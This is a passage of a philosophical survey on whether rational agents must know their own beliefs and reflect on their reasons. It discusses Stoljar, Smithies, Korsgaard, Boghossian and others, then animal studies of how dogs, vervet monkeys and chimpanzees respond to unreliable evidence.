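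Rational agents abide by the introspection principle rather than merely conforming to it, which could happen by chance. Stoljar compares this to following the grammar of one's first language. English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball" because they implicitly know the rule, though most of them could not state it. In the same way, a rational agent who has never heard of the introspection principle can form beliefs about her conscious states because she implicitly knows it.

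The theory may seem circular, because to obey the rule "if you see a fox, believe that you see a fox", you would first have to know that you see a fox, which is what the theory is meant to explain. Stoljar answers that you can follow this rule in the way you follow the rule against contradictions, which doesn't require you to identify each of your beliefs and compare them. You only have to know the rule and, because you know it, tend to avoid contradictions.

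Armstrong and Shoemaker also think that conscious states and beliefs about them go together, but they give different explanations. Armstrong holds that, by an empirical law of psychology, people in conscious states will believe that they are in them under the right conditions. Stoljar objects that such a law could fail to hold in a rational creature, so self-blindness would be possible. He adds that a law connecting a belief with the facts does not by itself justify the belief.

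Shoemaker's theory, constitutivism, makes the connection much tighter. If you believe that it is raining, are rational and have the concept of belief, then you already believe that you believe it, because the second belief consists of nothing more than meeting those conditions. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), he restricts this to "available" beliefs, which the person is ready to assent to, reason from and act on. Stoljar finds the theory implausible because an irrational person can also believe that she believes something, so rationality can hardly be part of that belief. He adds that Shoemaker's list of rational requirements is too short. Even if someone avoids contradictions, pursues her goals sensibly and consciously sees a fox, it does not follow that she believes she sees it.

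This last objection also reveals a weakness in Stoljar's own theory. The person who sees the fox but forms no belief about seeing it meets all the more familiar requirements of rationality. Stoljar can say she falls short only because he counts the introspection principle as a further requirement. Someone who rejects the principle could say she is perfectly rational and just not very introspective. The impossibility of self-blindness can't settle this disagreement, because whether she is both rational and self-blind depends on whether the principle is correct.

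Stoljar argues for the principle indirectly, by showing how many separate puzzles about self-knowledge it solves, according to Friction's *152. Daniel Stoljar*, a podcast episode about his book *The Introspection Principle*. One such puzzle is why we can find out whether we believe something by thinking about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar proposes that a belief is conscious, in the relevant sense, when we attend to what it is about. When Ana considers whether her train leaves at nine, her belief that it does becomes conscious, and the principle then requires her to believe that she has this belief. This explanation is neat, but it depends on an unusual notion of a conscious belief, and Evans's successors offer other explanations.

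Parrott also thinks that the nature of rationality explains why self-blindness is impossible. He accepts for the sake of argument that it is impossible, and points out that two things can always occur together in rational agents without either being part of the other. A belief and the belief that one has it could therefore be separate states, as Armstrong thought. This view also makes it easier to explain how people can be wrong about what they believe.

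Parrott's own explanation starts from how a rational person regards her beliefs. Suppose I notice that I keep checking the locks and looking over my shoulder, and conclude that I believe my neighbourhood is unsafe. My behaviour is good evidence that I have this belief, but no evidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe. I have learned about the belief as I might learn about a stranger's, and it could conflict with what I would conclude by thinking about crime in the area. Parrott accepts that a rational person may sometimes have to learn about her beliefs this way. But he thinks she cannot always do so, because a rational person who attributes a belief to herself must normally take it to depend on her reasons for it. His conclusion applies to agents that can consciously attribute beliefs to themselves, and leaves open whether a rational agent must be able to do that.

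### Self-knowledge as an ideal

Smithies, in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, argues that Moore's paradox supports a much stronger requirement. He first argues that the paradox concerns belief as well as speech. Wittgenstein imagined a railway employee who announces a train and adds that he personally doesn't believe it. This is not absurd, because the announcement does not express the employee's own belief. Smithies infers that when Moore's sentence is absurd, the problem is the belief it expresses.

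If rational people could be ignorant of what they believe, someone might rationally believe that it is raining while having good evidence that she does not believe it. It would then seem rational for her to believe Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." Smithies thinks that believing this always involves some irrationality, and he concludes that a fully rational agent would know what she believes. His theory of introspection is meant to explain how she could, since it holds that believing that it is raining always gives you a reason to believe that you believe it. He also argues that a demon could deceive you about your surroundings without making you irrational, but could not do so about your own beliefs.

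People are often wrong about what they believe. Smithies replies that knowing all of one's beliefs is an ideal of rationality, like never having inconsistent beliefs, and that someone can fall short of it and still be rational by ordinary standards. For example, philosophers who believe that there are no such things as beliefs fall into Moore's paradox, but they are not irrational in the way that a delusional patient is.

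Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, disagrees that the paradox supports any such requirement. He considers several versions, including these:

- If you believe something, you must know that you believe it.
- If you believe something, you must believe that you believe it.
- If you believe something, you must not believe that you don't believe it.

Barnett is careful not to reject these principles too quickly, because two common objections to them also apply to the principle that we should believe what follows logically from our beliefs. One objection is that the first two would require infinitely many beliefs, since I would have to believe that I believe that it is raining, then believe that I believe that, and so on. But any belief also has infinitely many logical consequences. The other objection is that a person can have good evidence against a true belief about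 herself. If many psychologists told me that I don't believe my mother loves me, perhaps I should doubt that I believe it. Logicians could likewise mislead me about what follows from my beliefs. Few people would conclude from these problems that logic has nothing to do with rationality.

His main claim is that we can explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence, "It is raining but I don't believe it is", without assuming that rationality requires self-knowledge. Many philosophers have explained it in terms of communication. Someone who says that it is raining usually wants her listeners to think that she believes it, and she defeats that purpose if she adds that she doesn't. Smithies objects that this does not explain why it is irrational to believe the sentence silently. But that also has a simple explanation. Anyone who believes the sentence believes that it is raining, which makes the second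 half false. It is irrational to hold a belief that one can see would be false if one held it, whether or not rationality requires self-knowledge in general.

Smithies could reply that this covers only people who put the two halves together. He thinks it is also irrational, although less flagrantly, to believe that it is raining and separately believe that one doesn't believe it. That is not so clear, because if George concludes from his missing umbrella that he doesn't believe it is raining, he is wrong about himself but might have had good evidence for his conclusion. Even if Smithies is right about George, the case supports only the third requirement on Barnett's list, which forbids mistaken beliefs about what one believes. An agent with no beliefs about its beliefs meets that requirement automatically.

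Gertler argues in *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality* that even if Smithies's conclusion were true, it might tell us very little about how people know their own beliefs. She thinks humans sometimes, and perhaps always, know what they believe by inferring it from evidence, and evidence can mislead even an ideally rational agent. So if ideally rational agents are never wrong about their beliefs, they must know them in some other way.

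She also objects to Smithies's account of belief. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when you consider the question. But we usually think that beliefs affect actions and feelings as well. A man may sincerely judge that women and men are equally effective leaders, yet consistently treat women as worse ones. Smithies's account implies that he can know what he believes just by considering the question. But on the usual view, it is much less clear what he believes, and his colleagues may be better placed than he is to find out.

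### Animals and machines

These theories are mostly about people, so applying them to other agents takes some extrapolation. Shoemaker's George has the concept of belief by definition, and the argument from Moore's paradox depends on his using it. A gazelle that lacks the concept cannot recognise anything odd about Moore's sentence or ask itself what it believes. It therefore isn't self-blind in Shoemaker's sense, so even a successful argument against self-blindness would not show that the gazelle is irrational.

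Stoljar's second background condition seems to have a similar effect. If the gazelle can believe that there is a predator but is psychologically incapable of believing that it sees one, the introspection principle does not require it to form the second belief. Its failure to do so is no more irrational than a baby's failure to believe that it is hungry.

However, being exempt from a rule is different from abiding by it. A toddler who pushes chess pieces around isn't breaking the rules of chess, but she isn't playing chess either. Stoljar says that being rational includes abiding by the introspection principle, and an animal that cannot form beliefs about its own states probably does not know the principle even implicitly. His theory might therefore imply that the gazelle is not a rational agent in the full sense, although it is not irrational. Alternatively, we could assess an animal only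 by the principles that apply to it. The gazelle would then be rational to the extent that it perceives accurately, avoids contradictions and acts sensibly on its beliefs. The three conditions do not settle which view is right.

The conditions also make it difficult to count failed tests against an animal. Suppose a macaque never declines a memory test, even when it has forgotten the answer. It might be unable to represent the state of its memory, or able but have no interest in doing so because the reward for declining is too small. The principle would count against the monkey only if the monkey could form the belief, had some interest in the matter and had no strong contrary evidence. The relevant state would also have to be conscious, which is hard to establish in a monkey and harder still in a language model. Even the condition about contrary evidence could matter for a language model.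 A model whose training included many statements that AI systems have no beliefs might have some reason to deny having any, even if it had them.

An agent can introspect accurately without being rational, like the man who turns on radios for no reason. Stoljar's principle is compatible with this, because it describes what rational agents do in certain conditions, which does not imply that anything that does the same is rational. A creature with one of Armstrong's inner scanners could form accurate beliefs about its mental states because of how its brain works, yet ignore evidence about everything else.

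Language models learn from text in which people almost never seriously assert Moore's sentence, so a model could avoid the sentence, and give matching answers to "Is it raining?" and "Do you believe that it's raining?", just by continuing text as people usually do. George was supposed to get these answers right by understanding what belief is and reasoning about what to say. The same answers from a model are weaker evidence of self-knowledge and of rationality, unless there is independent reason to think that the model produces them in a similar way.

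## Whether responding to reasons requires reflecting on them

Even if Shoemaker and Stoljar are wrong about self-knowledge, the gazelle at the waterhole may still not be rational, because it never considers whether a rustle is a good reason to run. Many philosophers think an agent fully responds to reasons only if it can reflect on them. Others think agents must respond to reasons before they can learn to reflect on them.

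### The case for a reflection requirement

Christine Korsgaard's argument starts from the fact that people can step back from their grounds for acting. As Kohler (2021) explains, Korsgaard counts animal movements as intentional because an animal's representation of the world guides what it does, which is not true of a plant. But she thinks animals are much less able to weigh reasons and choose between them. When the gazelle hears the rustle, it takes fright and runs. A hiker might feel the same urge, but she can ask herself whether the noise is really a reason to run. Once she has asked, the strength of the urge no longer determines whether she runs, and if she does run, it is because she has accepted the noise as a reason.

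The hiker has a problem that the gazelle doesn't, but this seems to show only that an agent who doubts her reasons must reflect to resolve the doubt. An agent that never has such doubts might be responding to the same reasons without reflecting.

Tyler Burge connects reflection with what he calls critical reasoning, in which a person recognises her reasons as reasons and can check, weigh and criticise them. *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality*, which opposes this view, illustrates it with a woman who believes that a mouse has moved into her house because she has found a hole in a bag of rice and what look like droppings on the shelf. To reason critically, she must be able to ask whether this evidence justifies her belief, which requires knowing what she believes and why. Burge adds that a critical reasoner's judgements about her own beliefs must normally be true and warranted.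 Otherwise, finding a flaw in what she takes to be her reasoning would give her no reason to change her mind.

It is very plausible that people need self-knowledge to criticise their own reasoning. However, Burge accepts that animals and young children reason without being critical reasoners, so his argument doesn't show that all reasoning requires self-knowledge.

Paul Boghossian (2014) argues that all inference requires taking the premises to support the conclusion, and drawing the conclusion because of that. Suppose I remember that it rained last night, know that if it rained, the streets are wet, and conclude that they are wet. I have inferred this only if I meet that requirement, which Boghossian calls the "Taking Condition". The condition distinguishes inference from cases where one belief merely causes another. If a quirk of my brain made me believe that my keys were missing whenever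 I thought about rain, I would not have inferred anything about my keys. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, adds that inferring feels like something we do, and that this partly explains why we criticise people for their beliefs. Anyone who rejects the Taking Condition needs another way to explain this.

Maria Alvarez raises a similar problem about animals. She thinks that an agent responds to a fact as a reason only if it somehow grasps that the fact favours a certain response. Otherwise it is responding to the bare fact. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, divide her challenge into two questions: whether animals can grasp that one thing favours another, and what behaviour would justify saying that they do. The gazelle's flight doesn't help answer the second question, because the gazelle would flee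 in the same way whether or not it grasped that a fact favoured fleeing.

Alvarez also thinks that most animals can't grasp facts, because facts have the structure of propositions, which are what sentences express. Niederl replies that reasons could instead be states of affairs, which are less finely structured. The gazelle might then represent danger in the bushes without having anything like the sentence "there is danger in the bushes" in mind.

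### Does reason transform the whole mind?

These arguments allow that humans may have roughly the same abilities as other animals, plus the ability to reflect. Matthew Boyle rejects this view. He defends what McLear (2022) calls a "transformative" theory, on which rationality changes how all of a person's capacities work, rather than an "additive" theory, on which it is one capacity among others. On Boyle's view, when a hiker flees from a rustle, her perception and fear already belong to a mind that can understand reasons, even if she doesn't stop to think. She is therefore not doing the same thing as the gazelle with reflection added.

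Boyle objects that additive theories face a problem like Descartes's problem of explaining how mind and body interact. If our perceptions and desires are of the same kind as a gazelle's, and a separate faculty of reason oversees them, it is hard to explain how reason interacts with them, or why together they make up a single thinker.

His alternative also has problems. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, argued that such theories fail to distinguish two ways of using perception rationally. Someone can learn where the door is by looking around, without reflecting on how well she can see. The talk also argued that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense we do, they do not perceive at all, which is very hard to believe.

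Another difficulty for transformative theories is saying how much of a person is transformed by reason. Some proponents count a capacity as rational if we can sensibly ask "Why?" about some of its exercises. Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’*, points out that we can ask why someone is walking over there, or why she is holding her breath. Walking and breathing would then be rational capacities. These proponents also hold that natural science cannot completely explain rational capacities, so physiology could not completely explain walking or breathing, which would be surprising.

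### Why some philosophers add language

In the railway strike example, Bill shows that he has reflected on his evidence by saying what it is. Melis and Monsó suggest that cases like this make it tempting to think that reflection requires language, especially since many philosophers doubt that a creature without language can have thoughts about thoughts.

Donald Davidson thought that an agent cannot have beliefs unless it has the concept of a belief, including the idea that a belief can be false. Suppose I believe that there is a coin in my pocket, and I am surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson thought that this surprise involves recognising that my earlier belief was wrong. He argued that we get the idea of an objective truth, which our beliefs can fail to match, only by communicating with others about a shared world. He called language "the organ of propositional perception", a remark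 Keil quotes in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*.

Research on apes suggests that requiring reflection is too demanding. In an experiment by Josep Call that Melis describes, apes saw that someone had hidden food in one of two cups, but not which one. After seeing that one cup was empty, many of them immediately chose the other. If a chimpanzee had first guessed that the food was in the empty cup, it could correct the guess just by representing that cup as empty, without also thinking that its earlier representation had been inaccurate.

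Robert Brandom thinks that to understand a claim is to know what follows from it and what would justify it, and that we acquire this understanding by giving reasons and asking for them. A parrot trained to say "red" whenever it saw something red would not know that red things are coloured, or that saying "red" rules out saying "green". John McDowell thinks that learning a first language brings a child into "the space of reasons", Wilfrid Sellars's phrase for the network of relations in which one thing justifies another. He also thinks that our experiences can justify our beliefs only because they already involve concepts. On his view, other animals perceive their surroundings, but not in the way that gives us reasons.

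Keil's position is close to Brandom's. He thinks reasons are answers to "why?" questions and that they "only come into existence by being adopted as reasons". He concludes that animals cannot act for reasons, since they do not give or ask for them. The claim that reasons exist only once adopted is more plausible for motivating reasons than for normative ones. The ice on Parfit's frozen canal is a reason not to jump, even if nobody has noticed it.

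Niederl sets out the general argument from language, which Hans-Johann Glock discusses, roughly as follows:

1. To act in the light of reasons, an agent must be able to reflect on them.
2. To reflect on reasons, it must think of them as reasons.
3. To think of them as reasons, it needs the concept of a reason.
4. Only an agent with language can have that concept.
5. Other animals do not have language, so they cannot act in the light of reasons.

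Glock accepts that reflecting on reasons depends on language, but rejects the first step. Niederl thinks the fourth step is also false, and that some animals can have the concept of a reason without being able to talk about reasons.

### The case against

Glock's main reply is that a person must already have reasons before she can develop the capacity to reflect on them. If having reasons also required reflecting on them first, no child could acquire either.

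Glock still needs to explain what makes something an action done for a reason. He contrasts pigs and dogs with the leopard frog, which supposedly snaps its tongue at any small black spot, whether or not it is a fly and whether or not the frog is hungry. A pig looks for mud only if it wants to wallow, and a dog can learn not to attack strangers. Their beliefs and desires can vary separately, and their behavior depends on both. Glock says that such animals act in the light of facts as they see them. Keil objects that once Glock adds "as they see them", his account is not very different from Davidson's, on which beliefs and desires supply our reasons. Keil's objection seems right, but it doesn't show that seeing the facts requires reflection.

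Fred Dretske's notion of minimal rationality is similarly undemanding. In one of his examples, a bird gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly and later avoids a harmless viceroy, which looks like a monarch. The bird avoids the viceroy because of what it represents and what it has learned about butterflies that look like that. Dretske thinks this is enough for the bird to have a reason, even if a bad one. By contrast, when a plant changes colour in a way that benefits it, the change is explained by evolution, not by anything the plant thinks.

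In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley gives a more detailed account of what makes a reason the animal's own. The animal must be able to combine ends and means flexibly, and it must be capable of making mistakes. She uses experiments on rats to show that flexibility comes in degrees. Rats that expect food in a certain place will keep going there even if doing so stops the food from coming. But they press a lever less often once pressing it no longer produces food, so lever pressing is sensitive to whether it works. The pattern reversed when researchers made rats associate sugar with nausea. The rats immediately became less likely to approach the food, but they kept pressing the lever until they had encountered the sugar again.

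Hurley argues that an animal can have reasons in one kind of situation without being able to use the same reasoning elsewhere. A monkey that knows A dominates B and B dominates C might conclude that A dominates C, but be unable to make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. She calls such areas of competence "islands of practical rationality". The monkey lacks a general concept of what follows from what, but its reasons for avoiding A could still be its own.

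Hurley's second condition is harder to meet. A thermostat is flexible in a simple way, but nothing about it determines whether it is failing to keep the room at 20 degrees or succeeding at some other goal. Hurley thinks animals can make real mistakes because their control systems are more complex and because evolution has given them functions. She admits this argument isn't conclusive, but points out that concepts don't solve the problem either. If a person reasons correctly about dominance but not about trees, we can still ask whether he is misapplying a general rule or correctly applying a narrower one.

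Hilary Kornblith argues that a reflection requirement leads to a regress. If my belief is rational only after I have judged that my evidence is good, that judgement must also be rational, so I need to reflect on it too, and so on. If the judgement can be rational without further reflection, it is hard to see why the original belief couldn't be.

The Taking Condition faces a similar regress, which Lewis Carroll anticipated in 1895. If taking my premises to support my conclusion means believing that they do, this belief looks like another premise. I then have to believe that the larger set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on. Melis describes several attempts to stop the regress by treating taking as something other than a belief. Boghossian later suggested an intuition, Christopher Peacocke a special kind of attitude, and Boyle a state somewhere between a belief and a blind mechanism.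 But Eric Marcus has argued that the regress arises whenever the thinker accepts in some way that the premises support the conclusion, since this acceptance would need support too.

Wright (2012) recommends dropping the taking condition. Smithies agrees in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that the condition cannot plausibly explain everything we ordinarily think we know by inference.

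Kornblith also argues that reflection is often unreliable. When people examine their reasons, they often find considerations that make them look sensible, and they become more confident without becoming more accurate. Someone who bought a car because a friend had one might examine her reasons and find only the car's fuel economy. This is a good reason not to trust reflection too much, but it doesn't refute Korsgaard, because an agent might need the ability to reflect even if she often reflects badly.

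David Owens questions whether even accurate reflection would make any difference. The woman already has the hole and the droppings as evidence of a mouse. If these haven't convinced her, he doesn't see how judging that they ought to would help, and he calls such judgements "an idle wheel". But reflection isn't always idle. Remembering that she has wrongly suspected mice every winter for ten years gives her a reason to be less confident, and that is a thought about herself as well as about the rice.

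### Replies and a weaker requirement

Defenders of reflection can answer the regress by requiring only the capacity to reflect. Burge says that the standpoint from which one reviews one's reasons "must normally be available", so a person need not take it up every time. Being able to reflect on any given belief does not require an infinite series of actual reflections.

But then we need to know what the ability to reflect contributes when it isn't used. Suppose an adult and a small child see rain through the same window, and both come to believe that it is raining. If they form the belief in the same way, it is odd to say that only the adult has responded to the evidence because she could have reflected on it. Boyle can reply that they form it differently, because the ability to reflect has changed how the adult perceives. The reply to the regress therefore seems to depend on the transformative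 theory, at least if reflection is a condition of responding to reasons at all.

A different reply makes treating something as a reason less demanding. Niederl and Virányi adopt Kurt Sylvan's proposal that to treat something as a reason is to be competently attracted to the responses it favours. This resembles Lord's idea, mentioned earlier, that responding to a reason manifests a kind of know-how. A good driver who brakes more gently on ice than on a dry road treats the ice as a reason to brake gently, even if she never thinks "the ice favours gentle braking". Niederl and Virányi note that even Boghossian admits that hardly any adults explicitly apply the concept of favouring when they respond to reasons.

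Others make similar proposals about inference. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that when rules built into our minds lead us from premises to a conclusion, we already implicitly take the premises to support it. Melis also looks for a form of taking that doesn't require reflection, which animals and young children could share. Boghossian himself describes quick, effortless inferences in which the thinker does not seem to take her premises to support her conclusion, although an adult could if she stopped to think. He discusses children separately, using the example of Jack, who sees Jill's bicycle during a game of hide and seek.

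The weaker requirement avoids the regress because a competence is not another belief that needs support. But Alvarez might say that this requirement gives up the distinction she was asking about. If a competence is just a tendency to do the right thing when certain facts are present, exercising it is no more than responding to bare facts.

One way to answer Alvarez is to consider cases where a fact stops being a reason. Suppose a gazelle ignores a rustle because it has just seen another gazelle walk into the bushes. The sound is the same, but it no longer favours running. This gazelle seems sensitive to what the rustle indicates. Alvarez could still say that it is responding to a more complicated bare fact, a rustle without another gazelle nearby. That would be harder to say if the animal adjusted correctly to many unfamiliar changes in what its evidence supports, including signs that a source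 of evidence is unreliable (undermining defeaters).

### Hegarty's middle position

Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that if animals reason innovatively about how to achieve their goals, they are probably self-conscious. Neo-Kantians such as Korsgaard and Boyle think rationality requires conceptual self-consciousness, while their empiricist critics think animals can be rational without being self-conscious at all. Hegarty takes a middle position and thinks that rationality and self-consciousness are connected, but that the self-consciousness need not involve concepts.

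Hegarty's main evidence comes from birds that make hooks. In a thesis on New Caledonian crows, Weir reports that one crow spontaneously made wire hooks when she needed a hooked tool. If she worked this out for herself, she had to represent a hook that did not yet exist and combine that representation with her goal of getting food. Hegarty argues that the best explanation of how she did this is that she also represented herself.

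He compares this with the role of "I" in explaining human action. In John Perry's example, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag. He stops to fix the bag only when he realises "I am making a mess". Nothing else he learned about the messy shopper would have made him stop if he hadn't known that he was that shopper. In *Cocka-Tooling Around*, Hegarty (2026) extends the argument to Goffin's cockatoos and suggests that a bird planning to use a tool has to keep track of its body as its own, in both its present situation and the one it imagines.

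The argument applies only to individual innovation. If evolution or social learning had already linked the relevant representations, the bird would not need to combine them in thought. Bluff and colleagues (2007) offer a reasonable test: the more contrived it is to explain a new behaviour as a generalisation from previously reinforced behaviour, the more plausible it is that something like reasoning is involved. The crow's case now looks weaker, because researchers have since found that wild-caught New Caledonian crows bend pliable stems when they make tools. When she bent the wire, she may have been extending something her species tends to do anyway.

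Even if the birds are innovators, neo-Kantians can easily reply that a cockatoo keeping track of its body has not asked whether its hunger is a good reason to make a tool. Hegarty keeps their idea that rationality and self-consciousness go together, but he describes a much less demanding kind of self-consciousness than they require.

Some opponents of the reflection requirement could accept Hegarty's conclusion. Hurley thinks that animals keep track of how their perceptions depend on their own movements, which she calls perspectival self-consciousness, and that this doesn't require a general concept of themselves. Hegarty disagrees with people who think that a rational animal need not represent itself at all. They could say that the bird imagines the hook pulling up the food as seen from where it stands, just as a photograph shows a scene from a certain place without showing the camera. Perry's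 shopper has to work out who is making the mess, but the bird doesn't need to work out which bird is holding the wire. Hegarty's explanation may still be the better one, particularly if the bird has to imagine moving its body in new ways, but the comparison with the shopper doesn't show that it is.

In any case, the argument does not apply to the gazelle. Running from a rustle is not a new solution to a problem, so the gazelle could respond to its evidence without the kind of self-representation Hegarty describes.

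### Three things that "reflection" can mean

Philosophers who say that rationality requires reflection may mean that a rational being must know what it believes, assess whether its evidence is good, or be able to state its reasons. Different arguments support each requirement.

**Knowing what I believe.** Burge's argument supports a requirement of self-knowledge for agents who criticise their own beliefs, and Shoemaker's supports one for deliberate attempts to resolve inconsistencies. Marcus makes a broader claim in *The Space of Reasons as Self-Consciousness*. If a person's mind is divided, with one part believing one premise and another part believing the other, she cannot draw a conclusion from both. Marcus argues that to think the premises together is to attribute both thoughts to the same self. If so, the apes in Call's experiment must either attribute thoughts to themselves or choose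 the right cup without reasoning from two premises. But it may be enough that a single process in the ape's mind uses both pieces of information. Boyle's theory also supports a requirement of self-knowledge, if reason transforms the whole mind. Hegarty's argument does not, because a bird could represent its own body without representing any of its beliefs.

Korsgaard's and Burge's arguments mainly support requiring an agent to assess whether its evidence is good. Boghossian's and Alvarez's arguments support a weaker requirement, that the agent take one thing to support another, which it could do without asking whether it was right to do so. Neither requirement obviously involves thinking about one's own mind, since the evidence may be a radio report or droppings on a shelf. The regress arguments count against requiring an explicit assessment every time, but not against requiring the competence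 that Sylvan describes.

Brandom's and Keil's arguments most directly support the view that responding to reasons requires being able to state them. Davidson and McDowell also give language an essential role, but their arguments are about what it takes to have beliefs or experiences that can stand in rational relations, not specifically about the ability to answer "why?" questions. Glock's reply is most convincing against this requirement, because children plainly do things for reasons before they can explain them. Someone can also answer "why?" questions without having assessed the evidence for her belief or knowing why she holds it. For example, a person who believes a rumour because she dislikes its target may still give a fluent answer about the evidence for it.

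## Testing whether animals weigh the quality of evidence

An animal can't tell us whether it thinks its evidence is good, so researchers have to look for behaviour that would be hard to explain unless the animal had assessed that evidence. Melis and Monsó think a good place to look is how animals respond to undermining defeaters, such as signs that a source of information is unreliable.

### Two ways to lose a belief

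An overriding defeater is evidence that a belief is false. If I remember leaving my phone on the dining table and then see no phone on the table, I should conclude that it isn't there. The rustle in the bushes is likewise evidence against the gazelle's belief that it is safe to drink. An undermining defeater is evidence that the support for a belief is unreliable, which does not itself show that the belief is false. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) imagine someone who sees apples in a cupboard and then learns that somebody put a hallucinogenic pill in her morning coffee. She has no new reason to think that the cupboard is empty, but she can no longer rely on having seen apples in it.

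Suppose that food is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and that I hear a rattle from A that is three times as likely if the food is in A as if it is in B. The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of A. Then I glimpse what looks like food in B, which is twenty times as likely if the food really is there. This outweighs the rattle, and the odds become 20 to 3 in favour of B. But if I then learn that I saw only a picture of food, which would have been there wherever the real food was, the glimpse was equally likely either way. Learning about the picture changes where I should look only because it cancels the glimpse, which returns the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of A.

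Melis and Monsó base their argument on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about other evidence. For an animal looking for food, a source's unreliability is higher-order evidence because it bears on the information the source provides, not directly on where the food is. To respond properly, the animal must reject or discount the next piece of information it gets from that source. Melis and Monsó think this involves identifying the information as evidence and judging it likely to mislead, neither of which the gazelle at the waterhole does. These are the two core features of reflective responsiveness that they find in Korsgaard.

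Weighing the quality of evidence does not obviously require language or thoughts about one's own thoughts. A person can judge a radio station to be a poor source of news, for example, without thinking about their own mind. An animal that lacks both language and such thoughts can be reflective to the extent that it can assess evidence without them. It is harder to accept that the woman who drank the coffee could assess her evidence this way, because she has to doubt her own eyesight.

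If the argument works, introspection is not necessary for rationality, even by the standards of philosophers who require a rational agent to assess its evidence. Philosophers who require an agent to know what it believes could still disagree. The argument leaves open whether introspection is sufficient for rationality, whether it is evidence of rationality, and whether self-reports can reveal an agent's reasons.

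Many animals, and children under three, have trouble reasoning from "either A or B", so a sceptic might doubt that animals can revise beliefs at all. Melis and Monsó reply that replacing a belief with its negation is easier, because the two possibilities can come to mind one after the other. Children can deny something false at about two, well before they master "or".

They also recognise that an animal could stop trusting an unreliable source without assessing it. After many disappointments, it might lose interest just from thinking each time that there is no reward here and feeling some frustration. They therefore suggest a stricter test, in which the animal meets the unreliable source in a new context. If it refuses to follow that source the first time, but readily follows a reliable one, it has probably recognised the source as unreliable.

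### Monkeys, dogs and lenses

Melis and Monsó knew of no experiment designed to test for undermining defeaters, so they relied on studies with other aims. In one, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth (1988) used hidden speakers to play vervet monkeys a recording of one group member's "wrr", a call that normally signals that another group has appeared. They played it repeatedly when no other group was around. The listeners quickly learned to dismiss that monkey's wrrs but still paid full attention to everyone else's. They also fairly quickly dismissed the same monkey's "chutter", a call that signals an aggressive encounter with another group.

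The chutter is a new context of sorts, so this result comes closer to meeting the stricter test than mere loss of interest would. However, the monkeys only paid less attention to the chutters, rather than ignoring them from the start. The two calls also came from the same monkey and had similar meanings, so a habit of ignoring that monkey's calls about other groups might have spread from one call to the other without the listeners assessing anything.

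Takaoka and colleagues (2015) tested dogs more directly. A person first pointed reliably to whichever of two containers held food, and the dogs followed the pointing. In a second phase, the same person sometimes pointed to the empty container. In the third phase the pointing was accurate again, but the dogs now tended not to follow it. Because the dogs might just have been tired of the experiment, the researchers repeated it with a new person pointing in the third phase, and those dogs did follow. Melis and Monsó think this is compatible with the dogs having judged the first person unreliable but not the second. A similar experiment with great apes also had positive results.

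Melis and Monsó's other main example is a study by Krachun and colleagues (2016) of whether chimpanzees can tell how things look from how they are. The chimpanzees chose between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee passed. They could in theory have learned to choose whatever looked smaller, but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such rules. Melis and Monsó conclude that the chimpanzees probably understood that the lenses were affecting how big the grapes looked. Only some of the chimpanzees passed two related tests, one with a mirror that made a group of grapes look more numerous and one with coloured filters.

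The lens study may not show reflection without introspection. A chimpanzee that thinks a grape only looks small may be representing its own visual experience, which could count as introspection under Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition. Or it may just be thinking about grapes and lenses, as a person can know that a stick looks bent in water without thinking about their own mind. The second interpretation suits the argument better, but the chimpanzees' choices are compatible with both.

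### The Acquisition Problem

Niederl and Virányi are sympathetic to the argument but think that none of this evidence supports it. Their objection, the Acquisition Problem, is about how the animals came to distrust the source. The dogs learned that the person was unreliable by following the pointing to empty containers, each of which was an overriding defeater. But repeated failures also weaken the association between that person's pointing and food, which psychologists call extinction. A dog with a weakened association would hesitate in the third phase whether or not it had assessed anyone's reliability. It would still follow a new person, because it had no bad experiences with that person and dogs tend to follow pointing anyway.

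They offer a similar explanation of the lens study. After choosing the large-looking grape a few times and ending up with the small one, a chimpanzee could learn to avoid the large-looking grape whenever it is in the box. This seems less convincing than their account of the dogs. Chimpanzees find it very hard to learn to pass up the larger of two amounts of food, and it isn't obvious why adding a box should make such a rule so much easier to learn. Still, their explanation shows that a rule tied to the apparatus could produce the same choices.

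The same problem arises whenever an animal learns that a source is unreliable through first-hand disappointments of the same kind as those in the test. Its later distrust then gives us no reason to prefer reflection to association as an explanation. Niederl and Virányi combine this point with a principle from Simon Fitzpatrick, that we shouldn't endorse one explanation of an animal's behaviour over another unless the evidence favours it. The principle applies to simple explanations too, so the dog study does not show that dogs merely form associations. People also often learn in this way that someone's weather forecasts are unreliable, and nobody infers that people can't judge a forecaster.

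### Chimpanzees with conflicting evidence

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda conflicting evidence about where food was hidden. An experimenter hid the food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee evidence for one of them. The chimpanzee chose a box, received evidence for the other one, and could then change its choice. In the first experiment, the strong evidence was a view of the food, and the weak evidence was a rattle when the experimenter shook a box.

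The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. As in the example of boxes A and B, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle in A and then sees food in B should switch to B, and one that sees food in B and then hears a rattle in A should stay with B. An animal that always stuck with its first choice, or always followed the latest clue, would get one of these cases wrong.

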